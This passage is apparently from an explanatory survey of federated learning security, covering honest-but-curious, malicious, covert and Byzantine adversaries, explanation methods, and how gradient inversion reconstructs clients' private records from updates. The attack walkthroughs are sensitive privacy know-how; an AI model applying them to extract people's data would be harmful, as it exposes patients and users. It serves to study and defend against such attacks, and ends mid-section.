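# Honest-but-curious and malicious participants in federated learning, and what explanations can safely reveal

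## What do the parties in federated learning see, and what counts as an explanation?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting change to a coordinating computer, which combines the changes and sends the improved model back for another round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had mobile phones in mind, because what people type and photograph makes good training data but much of it is too private to collect. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that by 2019 Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard, and that others had proposed it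 for hospitals, insurers and drug companies.

A client is a party that holds data and trains on it. The server is the coordinating party, and "participant" covers both. A client's update is the gradient or changed model weights it sends after training.

Keeping each participant's records local limits what participants can learn about one another, but they still exchange updates and models, both of which depend on the records. Security researchers usually consider two kinds of adversary. An honest-but-curious participant follows the protocol and infers whatever it can, while a malicious one may break the protocol. Explanations of the model's behaviour create further risks, since a curious participant can search an explanation for clues about the records and a malicious one can try to falsify it.

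### One round of training

A round begins when the server picks some of the available clients. Phones typically qualify only while idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The chosen clients download the current model weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) and train on their own records. The server then collects their updates, combines them and applies the result to the shared model. Avent and colleagues estimate that a model trained on phones needs 500 to 10,000 rounds, over one to ten days.

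The standard rule for combining updates is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in the same paper. Client $k$ starts from the shared weights $w_t$ and repeatedly takes the step $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell$ measures the model's error on a small batch $b$ of local records, $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of that error with respect to the weights, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. It finishes with its own weights $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes an average in which clients with more records count for more:

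$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of records at client $k$ and $n$ the total over the clients in the round.

Suppose two hospitals train a model with a single weight, currently 1.0, and a learning rate of 0.1. Hospital A has 100 records with an average gradient of −4, and Hospital B has 300 with an average gradient of +2. After one step, A's copy of the weight is 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4 and B's is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The server then computes the new shared weight as 0.25 × 1.4 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.95.

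Averaging the two gradients first gives the same result, since the weighted mean gradient is 0.5 and 1.0 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. With a single local step, sending weights is therefore no more or less private than sending gradients, because anyone who knows the starting weight and the learning rate can convert one into the other. In practice clients take many local steps, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in the experiments of McMahan and colleagues. The conversion is then no longer exact, because the change in weights combines many gradients computed at different points.

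### What each party observes

A client sees its own data, its own update and the shared model at the start of every round it joins, but not the other clients' updates. In a federation of two, it can still work out the other client's update if it knows the record counts. Hospital A sent 1.4 and got back 0.95, so it can calculate that B sent (0.95 − 0.35) / 0.75 = 0.8. With a thousand clients, the same subtraction gives only an average of the other 999 updates.

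The server holds no training records, but in plain federated averaging it receives every client's update separately in every round. Two common protections limit what the server can learn. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' messages, and differential privacy adds calibrated noise. The engineers who commissioned the training may also see several versions of the model from runs with different settings.

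An outside user has access only to the finished model. If the model is offered as a service, the user can submit a record and read the prediction. If it ships inside an app, someone who fully compromises the device can also read the weights. Avent and colleagues note that a model for phones may be sent to hundreds of millions of devices.

In the usual setting, every client holds the full model from the first round it joins. It can run the model on any record, real or invented, and compute derivatives through it without asking anyone. Much of the research on explanations considers a different adversary. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) compares 25 privacy attacks that use explanations, and in many of them the adversary is an outsider who gets explanations from a prediction service. Switching off the service's explanations would deprive the outsider of information, but a client could compute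 most of those explanations itself and would lose only the ones that depend on other participants' data or updates.

Google's current training system for Gboard works differently. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how phones encrypt their training examples and upload them once. Servers then do all the training inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off areas of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program they are running. The phones compute no gradients and receive no intermediate models, and the operator sees only what the published program releases. In 2019, Avent and colleagues advised against sending raw examples to such an environment, arguing that gradients would expose less if the hardware's security failed. Their definition of federated learning also required raw data to stay where it was stored.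 *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) replaces that definition with one based on the client's control over its data rather than the data's location, and the newer Gboard system fits this definition.

### How the data are divided

In horizontal federation, the clients have the same features for different people. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of hospitals studying a rare disease, which have different patients but keep similar records on each. In vertical federation, the clients have different features for the same people, as when a bank and a telecom operator in one city serve the same residents. Federated averaging applies to the horizontal case, where every client can train the same model.

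Vertical federation needs a different design, in which one client usually holds the labels (the outcomes to predict) and also acts as the server, as *Survey of Privacy Threats and Countermeasures in Federated Learning* (2024) describes. Each of the other clients has a partial model that turns its features into an embedding, a list of numbers summarising them. The label holder joins the embeddings, makes a prediction, and sends each client the gradient it needs to improve its partial model. No client has the full model, even after training. In the setup that *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) describes, the label holder must request new embeddings from the other clients for every prediction. Explaining a prediction also requires the clients to cooperate, because the label holder can trace it back only to the embeddings, and only the client that produced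 an embedding can trace it further, to the original features.

Few vertical federated learning systems are in use. For *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 public databases at a time and looked for pairs that could in principle train together. The records matched completely in only 0.2% of those pairs, although most existing algorithms assume a complete match.

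The number of clients matters as much as the shape of their data. A federation of institutions typically has 2 to 100 clients, and the server can identify each one. Every client can take part in every round. A federation of phones may draw on billions of devices, but it uses perhaps 50 to 5,000 in a round, and any one phone will probably take part only once. A hospital can therefore see how the model changes throughout training, while a phone will probably see only one version of it.

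Clients' data also differ in content and quantity. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if every client's records resemble a random draw from the pooled data. Federated data are almost always non-IID, because each client's records come from one person, place or institution. Avent and colleagues describe several ways this happens. Some labels are common at one client and absent at another, as with photographs of kangaroos, which come from Australia or from zoos. Items with the same label can look different, as parked cars do in regions with snow. The same features can also carry different labels, since people continue the same phrase with different words. Some clients have far more data than others.

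Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning*, measured how much accuracy falls when data are spread unevenly among clients. They divided CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, among 30 simulated clients. Federated averaging reached 66.12% accuracy when the classes were spread evenly and 43.22% under the most uneven split they tried. The same network trained on the pooled data reached 70.50%. Most of the loss came at the most uneven splits, and adding different amounts of noise to different clients' images made almost no difference. Uneven data also make honest clients harder to recognise, because an honest hospital with unusual patients may send an update unlike anyone else's.

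### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is any output meant to show why a model behaves as it does, beyond the prediction itself. Some models can be explained with little more than their own formula. *Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Lopez-Ramos, Leiser and colleagues, 2024) separates interpretable models, such as small decision trees, from explanation methods, which do extra computation on a model too complicated to follow. To illustrate these methods, suppose a toy model scores a patient's risk as 3 × (packs of cigarettes a day) + 0.1 × (age) and flags any score above 10. A sixty-year-old who smokes two packs a day scores 6 + 6 = 12 and is flagged. This patient's record is the query record, the one whose prediction someone wants explained, and it need not have been in the training data.

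An input gradient is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature. Here it is 3 for cigarettes and 0.1 for age. (The gradient in a client's update is taken with respect to the weights instead.) An image has one derivative per pixel, and a saliency map shows the sizes of these derivatives as brightness. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, the brightest pixels in the map for the "cat" score are those where a small change would alter that score most.

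Such maps show fine detail but separate classes poorly, and the "cat" and "dog" maps of one photograph can look nearly identical. Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, gives up detail to fix this. It works on convolutional networks, whose last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly it affects the score $y^c$ for class $c$, adds the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero:

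$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. If two grids have weights 2 and −1, a cell where they read 3 and 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, and a cell where they read 0 and 4 gets −4, which becomes 0. The result is a heatmap of perhaps 14 by 14 cells that covers the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog".

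Shapley attributions come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. In the version of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the players are the features in a set $F$, and $v(S)$ is the output one would expect from the model knowing only the features in $S$. Feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

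which is the change that learning feature $i$ makes to the expected output, averaged over every order in which one could learn the features. The attributions and the baseline $v(\varnothing)$ add up exactly to the prediction. For a linear model with independent features the formula shrinks to the feature's weight times its distance from the average. If hospital A's patients smoke half a pack on average and have a mean age of 50, the baseline is 6.5, smoking contributes 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 and age 0.1 × 10 = 1, which makes 12.

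The averages have to come from a set of reference records, and nobody in a federation holds all of them. If hospital B's patients average 1.5 packs and 60 years, B's attributions for the same patient under the same model are 1.5 for smoking and 0 for age, on a baseline of 10.5. Both hospitals have calculated correctly, but their attributions differ because they used different reference records. Little is known about how much federated training changes explanations in practice. Only one of the 37 studies that Lopez-Ramos and colleagues reviewed had measured it.

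A counterfactual is a nearby record that would have received a different prediction. For example, at 1.3 packs a day the patient would score 9.9 and not be flagged. A global surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate a complicated one on all inputs, such as the rule "flag anyone who smokes more than 1.5 packs a day". The surrogate is only an approximation. The toy model gives an eighty-year-old who smokes one pack a day a score of 11, which is high enough to be flagged, but the rule would not flag that patient.

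Contribution scores explain the training rather than a prediction. Each score measures how much one client's data or updates improved the shared model, and can be computed with the Shapley formula, using clients in place of features and accuracy in place of the output. Suppose the untrained model is 50% accurate, and training raises this to 60% at hospital A alone, 70% at B alone, and 90% at both. A adds 10 points if it joins first and 20 if it joins second, so its score is the average, 15. B adds 20 or 30 points, so its score is 25. Federations use these scores to divide rewards, which matters most when the clients are also competitors.

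### Who may receive an explanation

The likely recipients of an explanation are a client, the server, an outside auditor, and the person a decision concerns. The explanations they can get depend on who has the model and who has the records.

| Explanation | Client | Server | Auditor | Person concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, saliency map, Grad-CAM | Computes it on its own records | Only for records it holds, or if clients send theirs | With a copy of the model and test records | For their own record, from a client or a service |
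| Shapley attribution | As above, with its own reference records | As above, and needs reference records | As above, and needs reference records | As above |
| Counterfactual | By searching with its own copy | For test records | For test records | As advice on how to change the outcome |
| Global surrogate | Yes | Yes | Yes | If someone publishes it |
| Contribution score | Its own, or everyone's | Usually computes it | To check rewards or trace a fault | Rarely of use |

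The table assumes horizontal federation without secure aggregation. Secure aggregation would hide the individual updates that many contribution scores need. The table also doesn't specify whose privacy is at stake. The person who requests an explanation may not be the person it describes, so Oksuz and colleagues distinguish between the caller, who requests the explanation; the data subject, whose record it concerns; and the adversary. For example, a doctor may request an attribution for a patient, and a thief may later steal it from the clinic's files.

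## What do "honest-but-curious" and "malicious" mean?

Both terms come from secure multi-party computation, the branch of cryptography in which several parties compute a function of their private inputs without revealing those inputs to one another. *Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Goldreich, 1998) starts with the easy case, where all parties trust the same outsider, who collects their inputs, computes the function and returns the results. The problem is to what extent parties who do not trust one another can achieve the same effect by exchanging messages among themselves.

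Suppose hospitals A, B and C have 2, 3 and 7 patients with a rare disease. They want to know the total, 12, without revealing their own counts. With no outsider to trust, they can pass round a disguised running total. A picks a secret random number from 0 to 999, say 641, adds its 2 and sends 643 to B. B adds 3 and sends 646 to C, and C adds 7 and sends 653 back to A. A subtracts 641 and announces 12. (Sums that reach 1,000 start again from 0.)

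### The honest-but-curious adversary

An honest-but-curious party, which cryptographers usually call semi-honest, follows the protocol but keeps a record of everything it sees. Its view consists of its input $x_i$, its random choices $r_i$ and the messages it receives:

$$\mathrm{view}_i = (x_i,\, r_i;\, m_1, \dots, m_t)$$

B's view, for example, is its own 3, the message 643 and the announcement of 12.

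A protocol is secure against such a party if the party could have made up its view from its own input and output alone. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, expresses this with a simulator, an algorithm $S_i$ that receives only $x_i$ and the party's output $f_i(x)$. For a function with no randomness, the protocol must compute the right answer, and some efficient simulator must satisfy

$$S_i\big(x_i, f_i(x)\big) \;\stackrel{c}{\equiv}\; \mathrm{view}_i(x)$$

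for all inputs $x$. The sign $\stackrel{c}{\equiv}$ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart with more than a negligible advantage.

For B, the simulator picks a random number from 0 to 999 in place of 643 and copies the 12. A's secret number was random, so 643 was as likely as any other value, and the made-up view has exactly the same distribution as the real one. For A, which knows 641, the simulator adds 12 to that number and gets 653. A and B therefore learn nothing from the messages that they could not have worked out from the total.

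The definition uses a simulator to isolate what the messages add to what a party already knows. For example, B may already know that C is by far the largest hospital, in which case the protocol did not reveal it. Requiring that a party "learns nothing" would be more direct, but it would not work because it does not separate prior knowledge from what the messages reveal.

Randomised functions need a stricter test. Goldreich's example is a function that should give one party a random string and the other party nothing. If the first party picks the string and also sends it to the second, the second party learns something it shouldn't know, but a simulator can still imitate its view with any random string. The full definition therefore compares the view together with everyone's outputs.

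When parties collude, they pool their views, and the simulator gets all their inputs and outputs. If A and B collude, they can subtract their 2 and 3 from the total of 12 to find C's 7. This is not a breach under the definition, because they could work out the 7 from the total whatever protocol they used.

But suppose a fourth hospital, D, with 5 patients, sits between C and A, so that the total is 17. B and D could deduce from the total only that A and C have 9 patients between them. B also knows that it sent 646 to C, and D knows that it received 653 from C, so together they learn that C has 7. No simulator could produce those messages from the total, so the protocol is insecure against two colluding neighbours.

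A protocol that is secure against honest-but-curious parties can become insecure if one party departs from it even slightly. Lindell shows this with oblivious transfer, in which a sender holds two bits and a receiver obtains one of them without revealing which. The receiver is supposed to send two scrambled numbers, only one of which it can unscramble. If it can unscramble both, it can read both bits, and the sender cannot tell. Goldreich nevertheless considers the honest-but-curious model realistic in many settings, because altering a program buried in complex software may be harder than recording its messages, and the operating system may keep such records anyway.

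### The malicious adversary

A malicious party may follow any strategy it can compute efficiently. It might not even use its real input, so a simulator that starts from that input no longer works. The definition instead compares two worlds.

In the ideal world, every party sends an input to an incorruptible trusted party. The malicious party may send a different input from its real one, or none. The trusted party computes the function and gives the malicious party its output first. The malicious party then decides whether the others receive theirs or only a notice that it has aborted. In the real world, the parties run the protocol and there is no trusted party. A protocol $\pi$ securely computes $f$ if, for every efficient adversary $\mathcal{A}$ in the real world, there is an efficient adversary $\mathcal{S}$ in the ideal world such that

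$$\mathrm{IDEAL}_{f,\mathcal{S}}(x) \;\stackrel{c}{\equiv}\; \mathrm{REAL}_{\pi,\mathcal{A}}(x)$$

Each side of the comparison is the joint output of the adversary and the honest parties. The comparison covers both secrecy and correctness. Anything the adversary learns, and any error it causes, would also have been possible with a trusted party in charge.

Goldreich lists three things parties can do even then: refuse to take part, substitute their inputs and quit early. An honest majority can jointly hold enough information to finish without the parties that quit, but it can't prevent refusals or substitutions.

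Suppose B enters 300 instead of 3. A announces 309, which is the correct sum of the numbers the hospitals entered. B could also have given 300 to a trusted party, so this is not a breach under the definition. B can work out the true total, 12, by subtracting 300 and adding 3, while A and C believe the answer is 309.

A malicious A can learn the total before anyone else and then announce any number it likes, say 20. This has the same effect as entering 10 instead of 2, except that A chose the 10 after seeing the total. The ideal world rules this out, because A would have to commit to its input before the trusted party revealed the total, and so couldn't aim for exactly 20. The hospitals' protocol is therefore secure against any one honest-but-curious hospital but not against a malicious A. Lindell gives another example, a sealed-bid auction, in which no bidder should be able to bid exactly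 one dollar more than a rival's secret bid.

A protocol can be secure against malicious parties but insecure against honest-but-curious ones. Suppose B alone should learn whether A and B *both* have a case of some disease, and A simply sends B its yes or no. Even if a trusted party computed the result, a malicious B could learn A's answer by claiming to have a case, so the protocol meets the definition of security against malicious parties. An honest-but-curious B uses its true input, so if it has no case, it should learn only that they don't both have one, yet the protocol reveals A's answer. *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security* (Hazay and Lindell, 2010) attributes this anomaly to a technicality and removes it by letting the honest-but-curious adversary change its input too.

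### Outputs and false inputs

In federated learning, the function is the training procedure, the inputs are the clients' records, and the output is the model. Both definitions compare the protocol with a trusted party that hands over the output, so neither limits what the output itself reveals. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, by Kairouz and colleagues, therefore separates how a system computes something from what it computes. Cryptographic protocols and trusted hardware protect the computation, while differential privacy limits what the result reveals.

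A designer also has to decide what counts as the output. If the function is the whole training run, clients should see only the final model, and every intermediate model is a potential leak. If the function is a single round, the intermediate models are outputs, and the definitions allow clients to see them. Plain federated averaging is insecure even against an honest-but-curious server if the server should learn only the average, because a simulator given only the average could not work out each client's update. The honest-but-curious assumption therefore covers only how the server behaves and does not limit what it learns.

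An explanation is another output of the protocol. Suppose the hospitals publish their total, 12, and each hospital's share of it (17%, 25% and 58%). Anyone can multiply the shares by the total and recover the hospitals' numbers, 2, 3 and 7. A protocol could compute these shares securely under both definitions, because a trusted party would have published the same percentages. Cryptography can hide the steps that lead to an explanation, but someone still has to decide whether the explanation is safe to publish.

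False inputs also pass through. If B enters 300, the shares become 0.6%, 97% and 2%. The arithmetic is correct, but the explanation wrongly attributes nearly all the cases to B. Similarly, a client can poison a model in training by labelling images of tumours as healthy tissue and then following every instruction. Goldreich notes that if parties can verify one another's inputs, each must join with its true input or stay out. In federated learning, however, the other participants don't see a client's records. They could agree to reject any count above 100, which would stop B from entering 300 but not 30.

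### Covert and Byzantine adversaries

Protocols that withstand malicious parties have often been too slow to use. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) proposed an intermediate model for businesses and institutions that would cheat if they could get away with it. A covert adversary may depart from the protocol in any way, but if its strategy could succeed with probability $p$, the honest parties detect the cheating with probability at least $\varepsilon p$, where $\varepsilon$ is the deterrence factor. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a strategy could succeed 40% of the time, the honest parties catch it at least 20% of the time.

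Aumann and Lindell offer three versions of the definition. In one, the adversary can send the trusted party a "cheat" instruction. It then receives everyone's inputs, and the trusted party exposes the adversary with probability $\varepsilon$. In the strictest version, the adversary receives the inputs only if it escapes detection.

Their protocol for two parties relies on spot checks. One party sends $\ell$ scrambled copies of the circuit that computes the function, and the other opens all but one to check them. The protocol also splits each input bit into $m$ random pieces, and its deterrence factor is

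$$\varepsilon = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\ell}\right)\left(1 - 2^{-m+1}\right)$$

Three copies and three pieces give 1/2, and ten of each give about 0.9. At 1/2, the protocol is only a constant factor slower than the standard one for semi-honest parties.

"Cheating" here means achieving something impossible in the ideal world. Entering 300 is possible there, so the deterrent doesn't apply to it. The model suits a server better. Kairouz and colleagues suggest a "trusted-but-verified" server, run by a well-known organisation that could break the protocol but would very probably be caught, which would damage its reputation.

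The Byzantine model comes from research on reliable computers. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) wanted systems to keep working even when some components send conflicting information to different parts of the system. In their story, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor who can do anything. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order the commander sent.

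With three generals, one traitor makes this impossible. Suppose a lieutenant receives the order to attack and then hears from the other lieutenant that the commander said "retreat". The commander or the other lieutenant could be lying, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. In general, coping with $m$ traitors takes at least $3m + 1$ generals. If the generals can sign their messages so that nobody can forge them, the problem is solvable for any number of traitors.

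Like a malicious party, a Byzantine component can deviate from the protocol in any way, but it may simply be broken. The aim is agreement rather than secrecy, so the generals share their information freely. In federated learning, an honest server makes agreement easy by sending everyone the same model. Lamport and colleagues also require that a few traitors should not push the loyal generals into a bad plan, which is harder to achieve. Their algorithm can combine reports by majority or median, and robust aggregation applies the same idea to updates. If the hospitals report 2, 300 and 7, the mean is 103 but the median is 7.

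### How federated learning uses the terms

Many papers on federated learning use "honest-but-curious" for participants whose goal is to spy and "malicious" for those whose goal is to poison training. This is only a convention, because the cryptographic definitions concern behaviour, and a participant can combine either behaviour with either goal.

*Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes the usual curious client, which uploads accurate parameters and tries to reconstruct other clients' data. But an attacker can also break the protocol to obtain data. The malicious adversary in *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024) sends a manipulated model to the client it is attacking. In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), a malicious server sends clients different parameters and compares their updates to try to learn about their data. *Dealing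 Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks that reconstruct training data from updates. It sorts them by whether the attacker is an honest-but-curious server, a malicious server or a malicious client, because earlier surveys had concentrated on honest-but-curious servers.

A client can also corrupt the model while following the protocol, by falsifying its data first. *SoK: Verifiable Cross-Silo FL* (2024) calls such a client a "forger" and places it between honest-but-curious and malicious. A forger is malicious under the standard definition, which requires a semi-honest party to use the input it was given, but it could count as semi-honest under Hazay and Lindell's amended definition.

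Some papers use these terms to describe goals. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) defines semi-honest clients as following the protocol while trying to infer others' gradients, and malicious clients as poisoning the model. It adds that a client can be both at once, which makes sense only if "malicious" refers to the client's goal, because no client can both follow a protocol exactly and depart from it. *SMTFL* (2025) gives its malicious clients both goals, stealing data and poisoning the model.

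Kairouz and colleagues classify attackers by behaviour in one chapter and by goal in another. In their chapter on privacy, an honest-but-curious client or server can inspect the messages it receives but cannot tamper with training, while a malicious one can do both. In their chapter on attacks and failures, they use "adversarial attack" only for attempts to make the model perform worse, and refer readers to the privacy chapter for attempts to infer data. A server that tampers with training to steal data is therefore malicious under the privacy chapter's definition, but its tampering is not an "adversarial attack" under the other chapter's.

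The meaning of "Byzantine" also varies between papers. Kairouz and colleagues treat Byzantine attacks as the worst case of untargeted poisoning, which aims to reduce a model's overall accuracy. *No Vandalism* (2024) lists poisoning and Byzantine attacks separately, and describes Byzantine clients as submitting incorrect models or none at all. A client that submits an incorrect model to lower accuracy fits both of that paper's categories.

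Li and colleagues sort threats by the stage of training at which they occur, instead of dividing adversaries into passive and active. Their list includes clients that exaggerate their capabilities to be selected, or overstate the resources they used to earn more. Such clients break the rules but may have no interest in anyone's data or in damaging the model.

### The dimensions of a threat model

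A threat model, which states what an adversary wants and can do, is clearer if it specifies each of these separately. The grid below draws largely on the actors and capabilities that Kairouz and colleagues list.

| | Client | Server | Outside user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Trains as instructed, or falsifies data, alters updates or drops out | Combines updates correctly, or alters the model or the averaging | Has no training protocol to follow, but can choose or manipulate queries |
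| Goal | Learn others' data, corrupt the model or gain undeserved rewards | Learn clients' data or corrupt the model | Learn training data or cause a wrong prediction |
| Knowledge | Its own data and the shared model in rounds it joins | Every update, unless secure aggregation hides them | Predictions, and the weights if the model runs on its device |
| Collusion | With clients in the same round, with clients in later rounds, or with the server | With clients or with other servers | With a client that passes on models from training |
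| Share of corrupted clients | Perhaps one phone in millions, or one hospital in three | None needed, but corrupted clients add to what it knows | None, unless it also controls clients |

A phone that misses rounds may have outdated knowledge of the model, while a hospital that joins every round can adjust its attack as training proceeds. An adversary that controls many phones can adjust its attack almost as often as the hospital, because most rounds will probably include some of its phones.

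How many colluding or corrupted clients a system can tolerate depends on what it has to protect. *Setup Once, Secure Always* allows up to $m - 2$ of $m$ clients to collude, so at least two remain honest. If only one were honest, the others could subtract their own updates from the sum to find that client's update, as A and B did to find C's 7. Goldreich's honest-majority model requires that fewer than half the parties be corrupt, and Lamport and colleagues require fewer than a third when messages are unsigned. One malicious hospital among three is within the first two limits but not the last.

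Assumptions about who colludes with whom can matter as much as assumptions about how many collude. *No Vandalism* assumes that the server colludes with no client. The dimension-compression system has two servers that must not collude with each other, although either may collude with semi-honest clients.

An adversary may also be honest-but-curious as a server and malicious as a client. Kairouz and colleagues describe one that can observe everything on the server without influencing it, while fully controlling up to a fraction $\gamma$ of the clients. A system might guarantee a certain level of differential privacy against this adversary, but only a weaker level if the adversary controls more than $\gamma$ of the clients.

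## What can a curious participant learn from model updates alone?

An explanation adds to the privacy risk only if it reveals something a participant could not already infer from the messages exchanged in training. An honest-but-curious participant can try to reconstruct private records from the updates and shared models alone. It can also attempt membership inference (deciding whether a record it already has was in the training data) or property inference (learning something about a client's records as a group).

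### The exact leak from a linear layer

In a fully connected layer, neuron $j$ computes $z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$ from the input $x$, its weights $w_j$ and its bias $b_j$. Let $c_j = \partial \ell / \partial z_j$ be the effect of $z_j$ on the model's error $\ell$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = c_j\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j} = c_j$$

A neuron's weight gradient is its bias gradient times its input, so anyone who has both gradients can recover the input by division. If the bias gradient is 0.2 and the weight gradients are (0.6, −0.4, 1.0), the input is (3, −2, 5). The server needs only one neuron whose bias gradient is not zero, and doesn't need the label or any information about the rest of the network. If the neuron is in the network's first layer, the input is the client's record itself.

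Clients normally average their gradients over a batch of records, which mixes the records' contributions. Suppose the batch also contains the record (1, 4, 0), whose bias gradient at this neuron is 0.3. The client sends the averages, 0.25 for the bias and (0.45, 0.4, 0.5) for the weights, and division gives (1.8, 1.6, 2). This is 40% of one record plus 60% of the other, but the server doesn't know the proportions. The proportions always add up to one, but some can be negative. If the second record's bias gradient were −0.1, division would give (5, −8, 10), which is twice the first record minus the second and resembles neither.

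This mixing does not affect every record. Many networks apply a ReLU after the layer, which outputs zero whenever $z_j$ is negative. A record that leaves a neuron at zero adds nothing to that neuron's gradients, so if only one record in the batch activates a neuron, division recovers that record exactly, however large the batch.

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) uses each recovered record to find others. The server runs the record through its own copy of the model, tries each possible label until the bias gradient matches, and subtracts the record's contribution from every other neuron's gradients. In the batch of two above, if the server recovers (3, −2, 5) from another neuron, it can subtract that record's share of the averages, 0.1 and (0.3, −0.2, 0.5). This leaves 0.15 and (0.15, 0.6, 0), and dividing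 the second by the first gives the other record, (1, 4, 0).

They tested the method on a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer and random initial weights. From a single gradient, the server recovered on average 99.7% of the photographs in batches of 64 from ImageNet, a standard image collection. It recovered 94.7% in batches of 128 but only 17.5% in batches of 256. For handwritten digits, the share was 48% in batches of 64 and 2% in batches of 128. Unusual records came out first, because they activate neurons that typical records don't. A patient with rare values would therefore probably be more exposed than an average one. (A server that alters the model can extract far more, but it is then malicious.)

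Local training also makes records harder to recover, because in practice each step uses a different batch. Repeated plain gradient steps on a single record do not protect it, since the input stays the same and the total change in the weights is still the total change in the bias times the input. But a client with 100 records that makes five passes in batches of 10 takes 50 steps, and the server sees only their sum. The server also cannot subtract a recovered record exactly, because the record's contribution depends on intermediate weights that the client never sends. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave this case to future work. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* that reconstruction becomes harder as the number of local steps grows.

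### Gradient matching

Most image networks start with a convolutional layer, which applies the same weights at every position. Its gradient mixes many patches of even a single image, so simple division fails. The server can search instead. It has the same model as the client, so it can compute the gradient that any guessed image would have produced and look for a guess that matches the client's gradient $g^*$:

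$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; d\big(\nabla_w \ell(w; x, y),\, g^*\big) + \lambda R(x)$$

Here $d$ measures the mismatch between the two gradients, $R$ penalises guesses that do not look like real images, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The attack typically starts from random noise, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the total, and repeats this thousands of times.

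It is often easy to find the label $y$ first. With the usual classification loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to a class's score is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the true one. For a single record, the last layer's bias gradient consists of these derivatives, so its only negative entry corresponds to the true class.

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced gradient matching in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), using Euclidean distance to measure the mismatch between gradients, and attacked small, shallow networks. A year later, Geiping and colleagues compared only the gradients' directions and penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which let them attack larger networks and sharper images. Li and colleagues report that both attacks worked less well on batches of more than eight images, and that GradInversion, a 2021 successor, handled batches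 of up to 48 by adding more penalties.

GradInversion also used batch-normalisation statistics (the means and variances of signals inside the network), which clients need not send. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) re-examined existing attacks in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* and found that some relied on strong assumptions and became much weaker without them.

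Larger batches and higher-resolution images both make the search harder. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the product of batch size and pixel count. Going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels raises that part of the bound sevenfold. The proof assumes that the matching problem has a single minimum, which may not hold for deep networks, but the paper's experiments show the same trend. Trained models are also harder to attack, because different images produce more similar gradients. Du and colleagues found that the attacks worked only in the early stages of training.

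### The evidence against image reconstruction

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case against the threat. It concludes that an honest-but-curious server is unlikely to reconstruct images by gradient matching from modern networks in their normal configurations, even when the batch is a single image.

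A failed attack may only mean that the attacker was weak, so the researchers made theirs as strong as they could. The server knew the labels, the client took one local step, and the researchers searched for an image that was easy to reconstruct. They also made better use of batch-normalisation statistics. In training, a network keeps a running mean for each internal signal, usually 90% of the old value plus 10% of the current batch's mean. Earlier attacks used this blend, but the server sent out the old value, so it can calculate the batch's mean. If the running mean goes from 2.0 to 2.1, the batch's mean was 10 × 2.1 − 9 × 2.0 = 3.0. On one older network, using the batch's mean raised the similarity between reconstructed and original images from 0.030 to 0.054, on a scale where identical images score 1. The scale separated success from failure poorly, so the researchers also judged the images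 by eye.

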